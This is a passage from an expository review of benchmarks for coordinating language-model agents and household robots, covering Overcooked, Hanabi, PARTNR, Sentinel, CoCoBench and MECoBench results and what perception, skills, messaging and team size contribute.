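| Demo cook, wide | Same | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | Pay to press a button that reveals the recipe | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | Same | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | Agree on signals during play, using feedback from deliveries | 6 | 155 | 172 |
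| Test-time protocol, wide | Same | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The coding agents led on every layout by a wide margin. Programs from different models also worked well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. The comparison omits off-belief learning, which *OvercookedV2* had predicted would do well on the two grounded layouts.

The instruction to work with strangers was important. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise their self-play score instead, the stronger models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. So a language model can also produce private conventions if its objective rewards them. Revision also mattered, since earlier studies that asked older models to write a program in a single attempt found that the programs coordinated poorly even in simple games.

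The models might have read about these layouts in training. Both Claude models could name all six, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and no model could reproduce a layout exactly. The programs also worked well together in two new kitchens, where self-play PPO agents scored 90 and 80 with their own partners but only 31 and 36 with others, so memory of the benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole result. The models may still have a broader advantage, because models trained on similar text may share assumptions about what a sensible cook would do, and people also rely on shared assumptions.

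In Hanabi, learned agents stayed ahead in some tests but not in others. Chirra and colleagues used two kinds of human-like partner: the networks trained on human games, and Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the basic H-group conventions.

| Agent | With its own partner | With another run | With networks trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
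| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning still did better than Claude Fable 5.1's programs when paired with other agents trained by off-belief learning, and about as well when paired with networks trained on human games. With Will-Hanabi as the partner, the program that had the conventions scored 20.3 and off-belief learning scored 5.2. The model could adopt a convention from a written description, which the learned agent had no way to receive.

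The hybrid in the last row is a neural network trained by self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the program that GPT-6 Astra wrote:

Total loss = self-play loss + λ × average of [−log P(the program's move)]

P is the probability that the network gives to the move the program would have made, and λ is 0.2. The penalty is about 0.14 if that probability is 0.5, and about 0.60 if it is 0.05. The network can still choose another move when it earns enough extra reward.

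The hybrid matched the best learned agents with familiar partners and did best with both kinds of human-like partner. Chirra and colleagues suggest that the two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. The program supplies conventions that a partner will recognise. Keeping track of a long game is hard to write as code, so the network learns to do it from billions of practice steps.

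## Household simulations that remove perfect perception and perfect skills

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the software gives each player an exact description of what is in view, and every legal move succeeds. A household robot has to recognise objects through a camera, and its attempts to pick them up can fail. Chang and colleagues built PARTNR partly to measure how much a planner depends on perfect perception and perfect skills.

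### How PARTNR creates and checks its tasks

PARTNR has 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses, with 5,819 different objects. There are four types of task, and the last three can be combined:

- **Constraint-free.** The agents can do the sub-tasks in any order, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink.
- **Spatial.** Objects have to end up in a certain arrangement, such as books next to each other on a shelf.
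- **Temporal.** The order matters, for example when the candles have to leave the dining table before the plates arrive.
- **Heterogeneous.** Part of the task is beyond the robot's abilities, such as washing dishes, so its partner has to do it.

A language model wrote the tasks from lists of the rooms, furniture and objects in each house. The simulator rejected impossible ones, such as clearing a living room in a house without one. The researchers then corrected and diversified 1,000 tasks by hand, and the model adapted these to other houses. In a manual check of the resulting tasks, 90% of the instructions and 92% of the goal checks were correct, so about 83% of tasks had no error in either. People also corrected the 1,000 validation tasks and 1,000 test tasks used for scoring, which are set in houses that don't appear in the training tasks.

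Each task comes with a short program that checks the goal. One instruction asks the agents to put the toys in the toy box and then set the plants on the shelf next to each other. Its program has five conditions: each of the two toys is in the box, each of the two plants is on a shelf, and the plants are within 50 centimetres of each other. Either of the room's two shelves counts. The program also requires the toys to be put away first, and everything to be in place at the end. A team that puts the plants on different shelves meets four of the five conditions, so its percent complete is 80%.

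### What each condition takes away

The team consists of a simulated human and a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Both can carry objects and open furniture, but only the human can clean, fill, pour, or switch things on and off. In the main tests, Llama 3.1 70B controls both agents using the ReAct format, so a failure may result from the simulated human's actions rather than the robot's.

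With oracle skills, the simulator carries out each action using its own exact information. The learned skills are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to control the robot using a depth camera and the target's location. Even with learned skills, the simulation leaves out most of the difficulty of grasping, because an object snaps to the gripper once the gripper is close enough.

The agents' knowledge also varies. With full observability, they know where every object is. With partial observability, they know the rooms and furniture but have to find the objects, and the simulator correctly identifies everything they see. In the hardest condition, a program called ConceptGraphs builds the world graph from colour and depth images. It outlines each object, chooses the category name that best fits the object's appearance, and uses a language model to infer which room the object is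 in from the ten nearest objects.

These are the main results on the validation tasks:

| Planner | Objects | Skills | Success rate | Percent complete | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic expert | Known | Oracle | 84% | 94% | 1,261 |
| One model for both agents | Known | Oracle | 74% | 88% | 1,347 |
| One model for both agents | Hidden | Oracle | 74% | 85% | 2,298 |
| Single agent | Hidden | Oracle | 73% | 85% | 2,519 |
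| One model per agent | Hidden | Oracle | 73% | 86% | 3,295 |
| One model per agent | Hidden | Learned | 57% | 76% | 6,495 |
| One model per agent, graph built from cameras | Hidden | Learned | 30% | 56% | 12,491 |

The heuristic expert follows hand-written rules and plans every step in advance. Its rules use the program that checks the goal, so it never has to interpret the instruction. It shows what is achievable with that information, but nobody could use it in a real home. Its lead over a language model that also knew the location of everything was only 10 percentage points, and 2 points on the test tasks (69% against 67%).

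### How much skills and perception cost

Replacing perfect skills with learned ones reduced the success rate from 73% to 57%. Building the world graph from camera images reduced it further, to 30%, although the paper's appendix gives 25%.

The loss from perception was measured only with learned skills, and perception errors and skill errors may make each other worse. A skill needs to know where its target is, so a wrong position in the graph can make an otherwise reliable skill fail. With oracle skills, the success rate would be 46% if the camera-built graph lowered it by the same 27 points, or 38% if the graph removed the same proportion of successes.

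Some perception errors were wrong labels, such as shelves identified as tables. Others put furniture in the wrong room, such as a living room table listed in a bedroom. If the instruction is to put a book on the living room table, and the graph lists a shelf there as a table, the planner may send the robot to the shelf. The robot would put the book down without any problem, so nothing would alert the planner to the mistake, and the team would fail the final check. The planner in these tests read only text, so it could not compare the label with the image.

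The camera-built condition still included some help from the simulator. After the initial graph was built, simulated sensors still picked out every visible object. Before the robot put something down, a program matched the furniture in its graph to the real furniture nearby. The simulated human also used the simulator's correct records. A robot in a real home would have none of this help, so 30% may be optimistic for this planner.

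The language models often failed to recover from skill failures, even though these produce an error message. Typical problems were failed attempts to pick up an object and incomplete searches of a room. Incomplete searches are harder to notice, because a planner that treats the kitchen as already searched is unlikely to go back for a missing cup.

Better planning can't make up for very unreliable skills. *PAIR* (2026) tested household robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The robots needed to place an object in 117 of 120 episodes, but placing succeeded only 1.2% of the time. It usually failed because the robots had already failed to pick up the object or open a door. Even with perfect plans, they failed to complete the tasks.

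Adding a language model planner to these robots reduced the share of sub-tasks they completed by 0.7 percentage points with one movement model and 1.3 with another. One reason was that the planner replaced instructions too soon. More than 80% of the instructions it replaced had been running for only five seconds. Letting the planner operate smart appliances directly through software raised success at operating devices from 0.4% to about 14%, because those sub-tasks no longer depended on the robot's movements.

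### Why two agents were slower than one

Two agents with separate planners took 31% more steps than a single agent and had the same success rate. When one model controlled both agents, they took 9% fewer steps than the single agent, a small saving for twice as many agents.

When Chang and colleagues gave the agents the location of every object, separate planners still took 1,916 steps, compared with 1,590 for a single agent and 1,347 for one model controlling both agents. Hidden objects were therefore not the main cause of the delay. The pairs with separate planners picked up their first object slightly sooner than the single agent did, after 995 steps instead of 1,122, but lost time later.

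The pairs spent much of that time on unnecessary work. In successful episodes, about 21% of the objects they moved did not need moving, compared with 5% for the single agent and 4% for the pair with one planner. The agents often repeated a sub-task because they were unsure whether their partner had done it, and sometimes they undid finished work. Some of the delay may also come at the end of an episode, which continues until both agents declare they are done. The robot still did about 60% of the sub-tasks, so the arrangement could save a person effort even if it does not save time.

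Separate planners succeeded in 82% of constraint-free tasks and 82% of spatial tasks, but only 60% of temporal tasks and 66% of tasks that involve changing an object's state, such as cleaning it. Chang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to difficulty with ordering and with the agents' different abilities. However, the single agent had almost the same pattern, with 58% on temporal tasks and 68% on tasks that change an object's state. Since it had no partner to divide work with, difficulty keeping track of a long list of requirements is a more likely explanation for both sets of weaker results.

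### A smaller and faster planner

Because a planner with 70 billion parameters is slow and expensive to run, Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy it. They ran the larger model on training tasks, kept 1,226 successful episodes, and removed the actions that had failed. This left 15,889 examples, each pairing a situation with the action the larger model chose. During testing, the 8B model controlled only the robot, while the 70B model continued to control the simulated human.

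| Model controlling the robot | Success on validation tasks | Success on test tasks | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 63% | 4.55 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 70% | 51% | 0.53 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 64% | 51% | – |

On the validation tasks, the fine-tuned model nearly matched the 70B model and was 8.6 times faster. On the test tasks, which were harder for almost every planner and for people, it was 12 points behind the 70B model. It was also no more successful there than the same model without fine-tuning, though it finished in fewer steps. Fine-tuning seems to have made the small model act more efficiently, but it improved success only on the validation tasks.

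Other kinds of examples did not help. Training the small model on the heuristic expert's episodes gave a success rate of 63%, lower than training it on the 70B model's episodes, possibly because the expert chose its actions using information the small model did not have. The 70B model succeeded 71% of the time with a similar solved task in its prompt and 73% without one.

The step counts leave out the time the models take to choose actions, which can be much longer for newer models. In an example from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), OpenAI's Sol completed a household task in six rounds and 434 seconds (about 72 seconds per round), while Anthropic's Fable took seven rounds and 198 seconds (about 28 seconds per round).

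### Why 93% for people and 30% for models is a misleading contrast

In PARTNR's best-known result, people completed 93% of the tasks and language models completed 30%. The 30% comes from the hardest condition, in which the robot had learned skills and a graph containing errors. The people saw the house on a screen, controlled a simulated body with a keyboard and mouse, and had up to three attempts at each task.

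With oracle skills and perfect perception, the same language model succeeded in 73% of tasks. Of the 63-point gap between people and models, 27 points appeared when perception became imperfect, 16 when skills did, and 20 remained without either problem. This split is approximate because the size of each part could depend on which advantage was removed first. The remaining 20 points also reflect more than planning, because the people had extra attempts and the model depended on a simulated partner that also made mistakes.

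This is a fair comparison between people and a complete robot system from 2024, but it does not show that language models were three times worse than people at planning.

### A test that changes only perception

*Sentinel* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of perception, though in a simulated city instead of a home. Five agents start in different parts of the city, which is about 800 metres across. They have to agree on a meeting place by exchanging messages, then all reach it within 1,500 steps. A map tool gives them rough routes, but ten guards called sentinels stand or patrol along the way.

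An agent that fills more than 0.1% of a sentinel's view starts a countdown from 15. Each second, the countdown falls by 10 times the percentage of the view that the agent fills, so an agent filling 0.5% has three seconds to escape. If the countdown reaches zero, the sentinel catches the agent and the team fails.

Lin and colleagues also present a planner called CoSaR. It uses its own images and its partners' messages to keep a map of known sentinels, the agents' positions and their likely travel times. If a route passes too close to a sentinel, CoSaR draws the route and the danger zone on a map, and a language model that accepts images suggests a detour. The map tool then fits the detour to streets the agent can use.

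The researchers ran each planner 84 times in each of four conditions, which combined standing or patrolling sentinels with the planner's own perception or oracle perception. The language model planners used GPT-4o. The tree search uses the same general method as the C-WAH baseline. The fixed rule picks the point midway between the agents' true positions and avoids known danger zones.

| Planner | Standing sentinels: own perception | Standing sentinels: oracle perception | Patrolling sentinels: own perception | Patrolling sentinels: oracle perception |
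|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSaR | 32% | 54% | 32% | 38% |
| RoCo | 26% | 46% | 30% | 38% |
| CoELA | 17% | 35% | 26% | 37% |
| Tree search | 11% | 33% | 15% | 19% |
| Fixed rule | 12% | 29% | 30% | 36% |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | 0% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

Perfect perception raised CoSaR's success rate by 21 percentage points with standing sentinels. It raised the tree search's success rate slightly more, from 11% to 33%, and also helped the fixed rule. Poor perception therefore hurts planners of every kind, and PARTNR's mislabelled furniture would probably have impaired a search algorithm too.

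With patrolling sentinels, perfect perception helped less. An agent that correctly recognises a sentinel still doesn't know where it will go next. In that setting, the fixed rule came within a few points of CoSaR, although the rule had the advantage of access to every agent's position. The Multi-Agent Transformer almost never succeeded, probably because, as in the TDW-MAT test, it had not learned the task.

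Communication also mattered in CoSaR. With standing sentinels, success fell from 32% to 21% when the planner could not use its record of positions and travel times, and to 19% when the program stopped extracting information from messages. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might plan better, but separate vision programs detect the sentinels, so replacing only the language model would not make the agents notice more of them.

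### Newer models with perfect perception

Better language models have slightly improved results on PARTNR. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on the benchmark, including o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. All the models received correct text descriptions and had reliable skills.

| Model | One model for both agents, objects known | One model per agent, objects hidden |
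|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 81% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 73% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 56% | 65% |

The paper defines success rate as the share of decisions that succeed, which is not PARTNR's definition. But the scores it reports are probably ordinary success rates, because its figures for Llama 3.1 70B match those of Chang and colleagues, and the other scores vary as much as yes-or-no results for whole episodes would.

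o3-mini had the highest success rate in all four combinations of planning and observability, but its lead was small. Each model ran for ten hours, so slower models completed fewer episodes. With 100 episodes, a success rate of 77% would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is as large as o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o with separate planners and hidden objects.

Reasoning did not clearly solve the coordination problem either. With hidden objects, o3-mini took 4,977 steps with separate planners and 2,815 with one planner for both agents. With known objects, separate planners took fewer steps, 1,952 against 2,347. Li and colleagues also saw models try to pick up objects in other rooms, leave one agent idle, and declare the task finished too early.

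These results update the original study's 73% figure, but not its 30% figure. A model that reasons well can still send the robot to the wrong piece of furniture if the text it receives is wrong.

### Whether seeing images helps

Chang and colleagues suggested that models with image input might recover better from perception errors, but did not test this. Evidence from other household benchmarks is indirect.

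*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 1,128 single-agent tasks to test 19 models that accept images. Two of its four environments have household tasks with ready-made skills, and the other two require small movements of a robot's body or arm. On the household tasks, images made little difference to GPT-4o's average. With images, it succeeded in 56% of tasks in one environment and 59% in the other, compared with 58% and 56% without them. GPT-4o mini did better without images in both.

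This is probably because the text already contained most of what the models needed. The menu of actions named the objects, and the simulator reported why an action had failed. In one environment, a model could choose "find an apple" and a ready-made skill would locate it. The one large exception was long tasks in the other environment, where GPT-4o succeeded 64% of the time with images and 36% without. The low-level tasks gave models much less of this help, and removing images reduced performance there by 40–70%. Even with images, the best model averaged only 29% on controlling the arm.

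Current models interpret images much more accurately than those from early 2025, but they still make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 98% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, visual perception errors caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

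More than half of the questions included an image, and the researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so that 73% does not mean that models misread most images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a harder test of visual judgement, attributes 53% of failures to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. The 24 models tested misidentified an object, a person or a person's role in 20% of the failures.

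For a robot, consistency matters as much as accuracy on a single image. If a planner had to interpret 20 images and got each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 20 right in 67% of episodes. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency by asking four versions of each question six times each, then calculating the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each. On the vision questions, this chance averaged 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, a robot has the advantage that it can move and look again.

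Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency from 55% to 98% on text questions about mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. More reasoning may therefore help a planner order its steps correctly without helping it tell a shelf from a table.

In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to PARTNR with a recent model. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna camera images as well as a world graph, and used PARTNR's skills to control one robot in seven long household tasks. They also varied what the robot remembered at the start. In one episode, it remembered a jug as being on the dining table when it was in the fridge.

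The model succeeded in 45% of 450 episodes using ReAct. Two more elaborate planners built on the same model did less well. One had the model set sub-goals for a symbolic planner and succeeded in 32% of episodes. The other searched over guesses about hidden objects and succeeded in 33%. The symbolic planner's robot attempted fewer impossible actions, but it sometimes stopped after completing its sub-goals without checking whether the whole task was done. These scores can't be compared with PARTNR's 73% because the tasks and starting conditions were different.

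Even with images of the room, the robot made basic mistakes about location. Using ReAct, it put an object in the wrong place in 29% of episodes. In one, it put a package on a side table instead of the centre table. Muriki and colleagues also tested the robot with flawed memory. They scored each episode by the share of the goal completed, reduced if the robot took more actions than a person had needed. The average score fell from 0.71 with accurate memory to 0.55 when information was missing and 0.52 when it was outdated. A robot working with a partner would often have outdated information.

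None of these studies gave a planner both a graph with wrong labels and the images that could correct them, so it is still unknown whether a model that sees images would recover from PARTNR's labelling errors. A direct test would run a current model in PARTNR's hardest condition twice, once with the faulty graph alone and once with the camera images added. The difference in success rate would show how many of the 27 lost points the images can recover.

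## Tests that isolate coordination between agents

In PARTNR, pairs with separate planners took more steps than one agent working alone, but the step count doesn't show why. They may have divided the chores badly or got in each other's way. Researchers have since built benchmarks in which each task depends mainly on one kind of coordination. Most of them give the agents ready-made skills, so that a good decision doesn't fail because of a poor grasp.

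### Four kinds of coordination, scored separately

Chen and colleagues published CoCoBench in August 2026. Its 897 tasks take place in simulated homes, with teams of two to four agents:

| Kind of coordination | Example | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Put a credit card, a phone and a pencil in three different places | Finishing later than a reference plan |
| Ordering | Put an apple and a lettuce in the cabinet, then close it | Acting in the wrong order |
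| Exclusive tools | Slice a potato and an apple with the only knife | Clashing over the knife, or taking too many steps |
| Handovers | Move a phone, a pen and a book to the desk by way of a side table | Overfilling the side table, or waiting at an empty one |

A scripted planner with full access to the simulator completed every task first, so none of them is impossible.

Besides the success rate, each episode gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agents coordinated on the way. For allocation, this is the speed measure described earlier, *M*ᵣ / *M*, with a maximum of 1, where *M*ᵣ is the reference plan's finishing time and *M* is the team's. For ordering, it is

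*C* = *p* × (1 − *v* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of operations whose order matters, and *v* is the number of ordering violations. The factor *p* is 1 if the team never attempted anything forbidden or impossible, and 0.5 if it did.

Suppose Ana and Ben, the robots from the earlier examples, have the cabinet task. Ben closes the cabinet too soon, so Ana's attempt to put the lettuce inside fails. If this counts as one violation among five operations, the factor in brackets is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The failed attempt also sets *p* to 0.5, so the score is 0.4. The robots can still reopen the cabinet, put the lettuce inside and complete the task, but their score can no longer rise above 0.5.

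The scores can also be high for a team that gives up. For exclusive tools, the formula is (1 − *c*/*a*) × min(1, *M*ᵣ/*L*), where *c* is the number of clashes in *a* attempts to get the tool and *L* is the number of steps. A team that picks up the knife once and then stops has no clashes and very few steps, so it scores 1. This may be why Cosmos3-Nano-16B, a small model for robotics, averaged 0.86 on these tasks while completing only 1.7% of them. The scores are therefore informative only alongside the success rate.

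Chen and colleagues tested 11 models as central planners with camera images. These are the success rates for seven of them:

| Model | Overall | Allocation | Ordering | Exclusive tools | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 84.8% | 57.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 38.1% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.1% | 78.4% | 61.8% | 88.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 89.4% | 47.1% | 75.7% | 40.6% |
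| Kimi-K2.6 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.6% | 81.7% | 30.7% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.6% | 95.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

A model's result on one kind of task poorly predicts its result on another. For example, Kimi-K2.6 almost always succeeded at sharing a knife but almost never closed a cabinet at the right time.

### The strange result on allocation

The two best models overall, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were among the worst at allocation. Without the allocation tasks, GPT-5.6-sol would have succeeded about 94% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 about 91%. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 95.0% of the allocation tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better on them than the larger Claude Opus 4.8. These results are hard to explain, because dividing up independent chores looks like the easiest of the four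 jobs.

Chen and colleagues don't explain this result. Their overall failure statistics contain some clues, since allocation tasks make up about 70% of each model's failures. Only 11% of Claude Opus 4.8's failed episodes included an ordering violation and 7% included a conflict over an object or place, so these problems explain few of its failures.

It didn't give up early either. Its successful episodes averaged 16.7 steps and all its episodes together averaged 21.2, so the failed ones must have averaged about 38. On average, the failed episodes got about 40% of the way to the goal. GPT-5.6-sol also seems to have kept acting for a long time without finishing, since the same calculation gives about 33 steps for its failures, compared with 16 for its successes.

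Some detail of these tasks, such as how the menu presents a drawer or how the program checks a light switch, may cause stronger models in particular to fail. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues do not break down the failures by kind of task. Until someone examines the failed episodes, the result is weak evidence that strong models are bad at dividing up work.

### Reaching the goal by breaking the rules

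Chen and colleagues also counted how often a team's plan was legal, meaning that it followed the task's coordination rules throughout. Claude Opus 4.8's plans were legal in 96.3% of episodes, but it succeeded in only 78.5%, so in at least 17.8% of episodes it followed the rules without reaching the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded more often (63.1%) than it produced legal plans (47.2%), so it reached the goal despite breaking a rule in at least 15.9% of episodes.

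The two measures can diverge because the success check covers only the final state and mistakes in the simulator have mild consequences. If Ben closes the cabinet too early, the simulator rejects Ana's next action and the pair loses a few steps. If both agents reach for the knife, one fails to get it. Two physical robots that reached for the same knife could damage each other or hurt someone nearby, so a success rate like Claude Haiku 4.5's probably overstates how well the model would run a team of real robots.

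### One planner or several, with and without images

To compare ways of organising a team, Chen and colleagues ran four models on a balanced set of 240 tasks:

| Who decides | Success rate | Average coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| One central planner | 48.0% | 0.69 |
| One planner per agent, with messages | 39.6% | 0.65 |
| One planner per agent, without messages | 36.7% | 0.63 |

Messages recovered only about 3 of the 11 points that the teams lost without a central planner. Timing may be part of the reason, because the separate planners choose their next actions at the same moment and each message reaches the others only in the next round. If Ana announces that she is taking the knife, Ben may already have reached for it. The central planner, which has every agent's view and history, avoids this problem by choosing for one agent at a time.

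In the same experiment, the models succeeded in 40.6% of episodes with camera images and 42.3% without them. The images added little because, as in EmbodiedBench, the menu already names the objects, and choosing "find" takes the agent straight to one. The result therefore doesn't show that household robots can do without good perception. PARTNR's teams lost 27 points when their information about the house had to come from cameras.

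Ready-made skills also hide most of the difficulty of a handover. In CoCoBench, an object that one agent puts on the side table is always there for the next agent to pick up. *DeCoNav-Act* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removes this guarantee. Its robots move and grasp in simulated physics, rely on their own sensors, and have to leave objects where a teammate can reach them. The simulation keeps running while the models compute their responses.

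Wu and colleagues tested three agent systems, and none completed any task with GPT-5.6-luna. The teams usually failed at navigation or grasping before they had anything to hand over, so the researchers also started some trials just before the handover. GPT-5.6-luna still completed none. With the newer GPT-6.1-sol, the best system left the object in a usable state in 26.5% of trials but succeeded in only 4.1%. When the simulator supplied guidance for the low-level work, that system's success rate rose to 33.7%, compared with at most 14.3% for the others. GPT-5.6-sol's 94.2% on CoCoBench's handovers therefore shows that it can work out who should carry what and when, but not that two robots could physically complete the handover.

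### How many agents to use

*MECoBench*, released by Liu, Zhang and colleagues in June 2026, varies the size of the team while holding the total amount of work constant. It has 96 household tasks, such as setting the dinner table, each in two versions, for a total of 192 cases. In the parallel version, every agent can go everywhere. In the sequential version, each agent is confined to certain rooms, so the agents have to pass objects to each other. In both versions, the agents choose actions based on camera images, but they also start with a list of places where each object might be.

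In the parallel tasks, a team shares 60 steps, so one agent can use all 60, two agents get 30 each, and five get 12 each. By default, the agents exchange messages before every action. With a second agent, 10 of the 15 models had a higher success rate, two had the same and three did worse. Qwen3-VL-32B improved most, from 58% to 80%. GPT-5.4 rose only from 85% to 90%, and the largest InternVL3.5 model fell from 83% to 72%. Each figure comes from 96 tasks, so a change of four or five points could easily be chance.

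Larger teams helped up to a point:

| Agents | Qwen3-VL-32B, with messages | Qwen3-VL-32B, without messages | Qwen3-VL-8B, with messages | Qwen3-VL-8B, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 58% | 46% | 27% |
| 3 | 83% | 50% | 52% | 40% |
| 4 | 84% | 47% | 47% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | – | 46% | – |

Liu and colleagues describe the results with messages as an inverted U. The decline in larger teams has at least two causes. First, agents got in each other's way. With five Qwen3-VL-32B agents, two agents tried to grab the same object in 57% of episodes. Second, the team shares a budget of 60 steps, which makes some decline inevitable. Five agents get only 12 steps each, which may not be enough to walk to another room, search a cupboard and carry something back. The best team size in this test therefore depends partly on the 60-step limit. If every agent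 had 60 steps, the curve might peak later or not fall at all.

Tasks with more objects gained the most from extra agents. When seven objects had to be moved, Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate rose from 38% with one agent to 75% with four. With two objects, one agent already succeeded 88% of the time.

The pattern was milder in CoCoBench, where the average success rate across 11 models was 48.8% with two agents, 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while weaker models declined more. However, each task has a fixed team size, so the larger teams were also doing different tasks.

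Communication overhead grows with team size. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested teams of up to nine agents on tasks without a physical space and found that this overhead rose faster than the number of agents. A leader can also become a bottleneck. In MECoBench, having one agent collect reports and assign actions worked well in small teams, but its advantage shrank as teams grew because the leader had to process more reports and write more instructions.

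### What messages contribute

Earlier tests with CoELA found that turning off messages made little difference to a pair of agents. Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect:

| Model, two agents | Parallel tasks: with messages | Parallel tasks: without | Sequential tasks: with messages | Sequential tasks: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 83% | 72% | 82% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94% | 86% | 62% | 6% |
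| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80% | 58% | 36% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46% | 27% | 7% | 4% |

The sequential tasks explain much of the difference between the studies, because messages matter most when two agents have to be in the same place at the same time. To pass an object in MECoBench, two agents have to be within two metres of each other, which usually means agreeing on a door to meet at. Without messages, Qwen3.5-9B's failure rate on attempted handovers rose from 40% to 90%. In CoELA's household tasks, by contrast, either agent could fetch any object alone, and in CoCoBench an agent can leave an object on a table until another collects it.

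Liu and colleagues also sorted the messages by searching for keywords, and compared success rates in episodes with and without each type. The figures combine all the models and are in percentage points:

| Type of message | Difference in success, parallel tasks | Difference in success, sequential tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a specific action, such as fetching an apple | +12.2 | +13.1 |
| States the sender's own plan | +4.6 | +16.9 |
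| States the sender's location | +9.1 | +7.6 |
| Reports finding an object | +5.0 | −6.7 |
| Assigns a broad job, such as searching a room | +1.9 | −11.5 |
| Corrects a mistake | −6.7 | −11.3 |
| Asks where a partner is or what it is holding | −10.1 | −15.5 |

These correlations don't establish that agents should make specific requests and stop asking questions, because both the model and the difficulty of the episode can affect the results. Better models may make more specific requests and also succeed more often for other reasons. Agents also tend to ask questions when something has already gone wrong. In sequential tasks, agents reported being stuck in 3.9% of the episodes with such questions and 1.6% of those without.

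Corrections probably help, although they appear more often in episodes that fail. Agents mostly correct themselves or each other after grabbing the wrong object, so episodes with corrections contain more errors to begin with. When Liu and colleagues compared parallel episodes with similar numbers of wrong grabs, the difference between episodes with and without corrections changed from negative to +2.4 points. In sequential tasks, it became +11.8 points.

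Messages can also do harm. In about 1% of episodes, an agent wrongly believed that the task was complete and told the others, and none of those episodes succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tested four models on long collaborative tasks, found no general link between more communication and better collaboration. The models succeeded in 0% to 50% of its coordination tasks.

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent knows when to ask for help, which is a separate skill from answering a request. Two cooks work in separate kitchens that share only a counter. One has the ingredients and the chopping board, the other has the pot and the oven, and only one of them knows the recipe, so neither can finish a dish alone. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, based on how many actions one cook has to perform for the other.

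GPT-4o succeeded in 94% of tasks at the easiest level, 34% at the fourth and 4% at the hardest. Ten people performed almost perfectly at every level. Most of the models were better at responding to a request than at making the right one, which fits the weak results on joint planning questions in *LLM-Coordination*. A wrong request also tended to lead to a wrong response.

Sun and colleagues then investigated why the requests got worse as a task went on. Writing the recipe with one action per line helped but did not eliminate the decline. When they moved a difficult step to the start of the recipe, the models usually handled it well. The models therefore seem to have lost track of their place in the sequence, rather than finding the steps themselves too hard. These models are old, and GPT-5.6-sol's 90.2% on CoCoBench's ordering tasks suggests that newer ones keep track better, at least when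 the prompt includes live progress.

### Wrong and missing information

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the list of likely locations is wrong or missing. In one condition they added 30% more locations, all false, and in another they removed the list. They increased the shared budget to 80 steps to allow time for searching.

| Model | Correct locations: one agent | Correct locations: two | False locations added: one agent | False locations added: two | No locations: one agent | No locations: two |
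|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 92% | 76% | 82% | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58% | 75% | 54% | 70% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85% | 89% | 78% | 81% | 29% | 29% |

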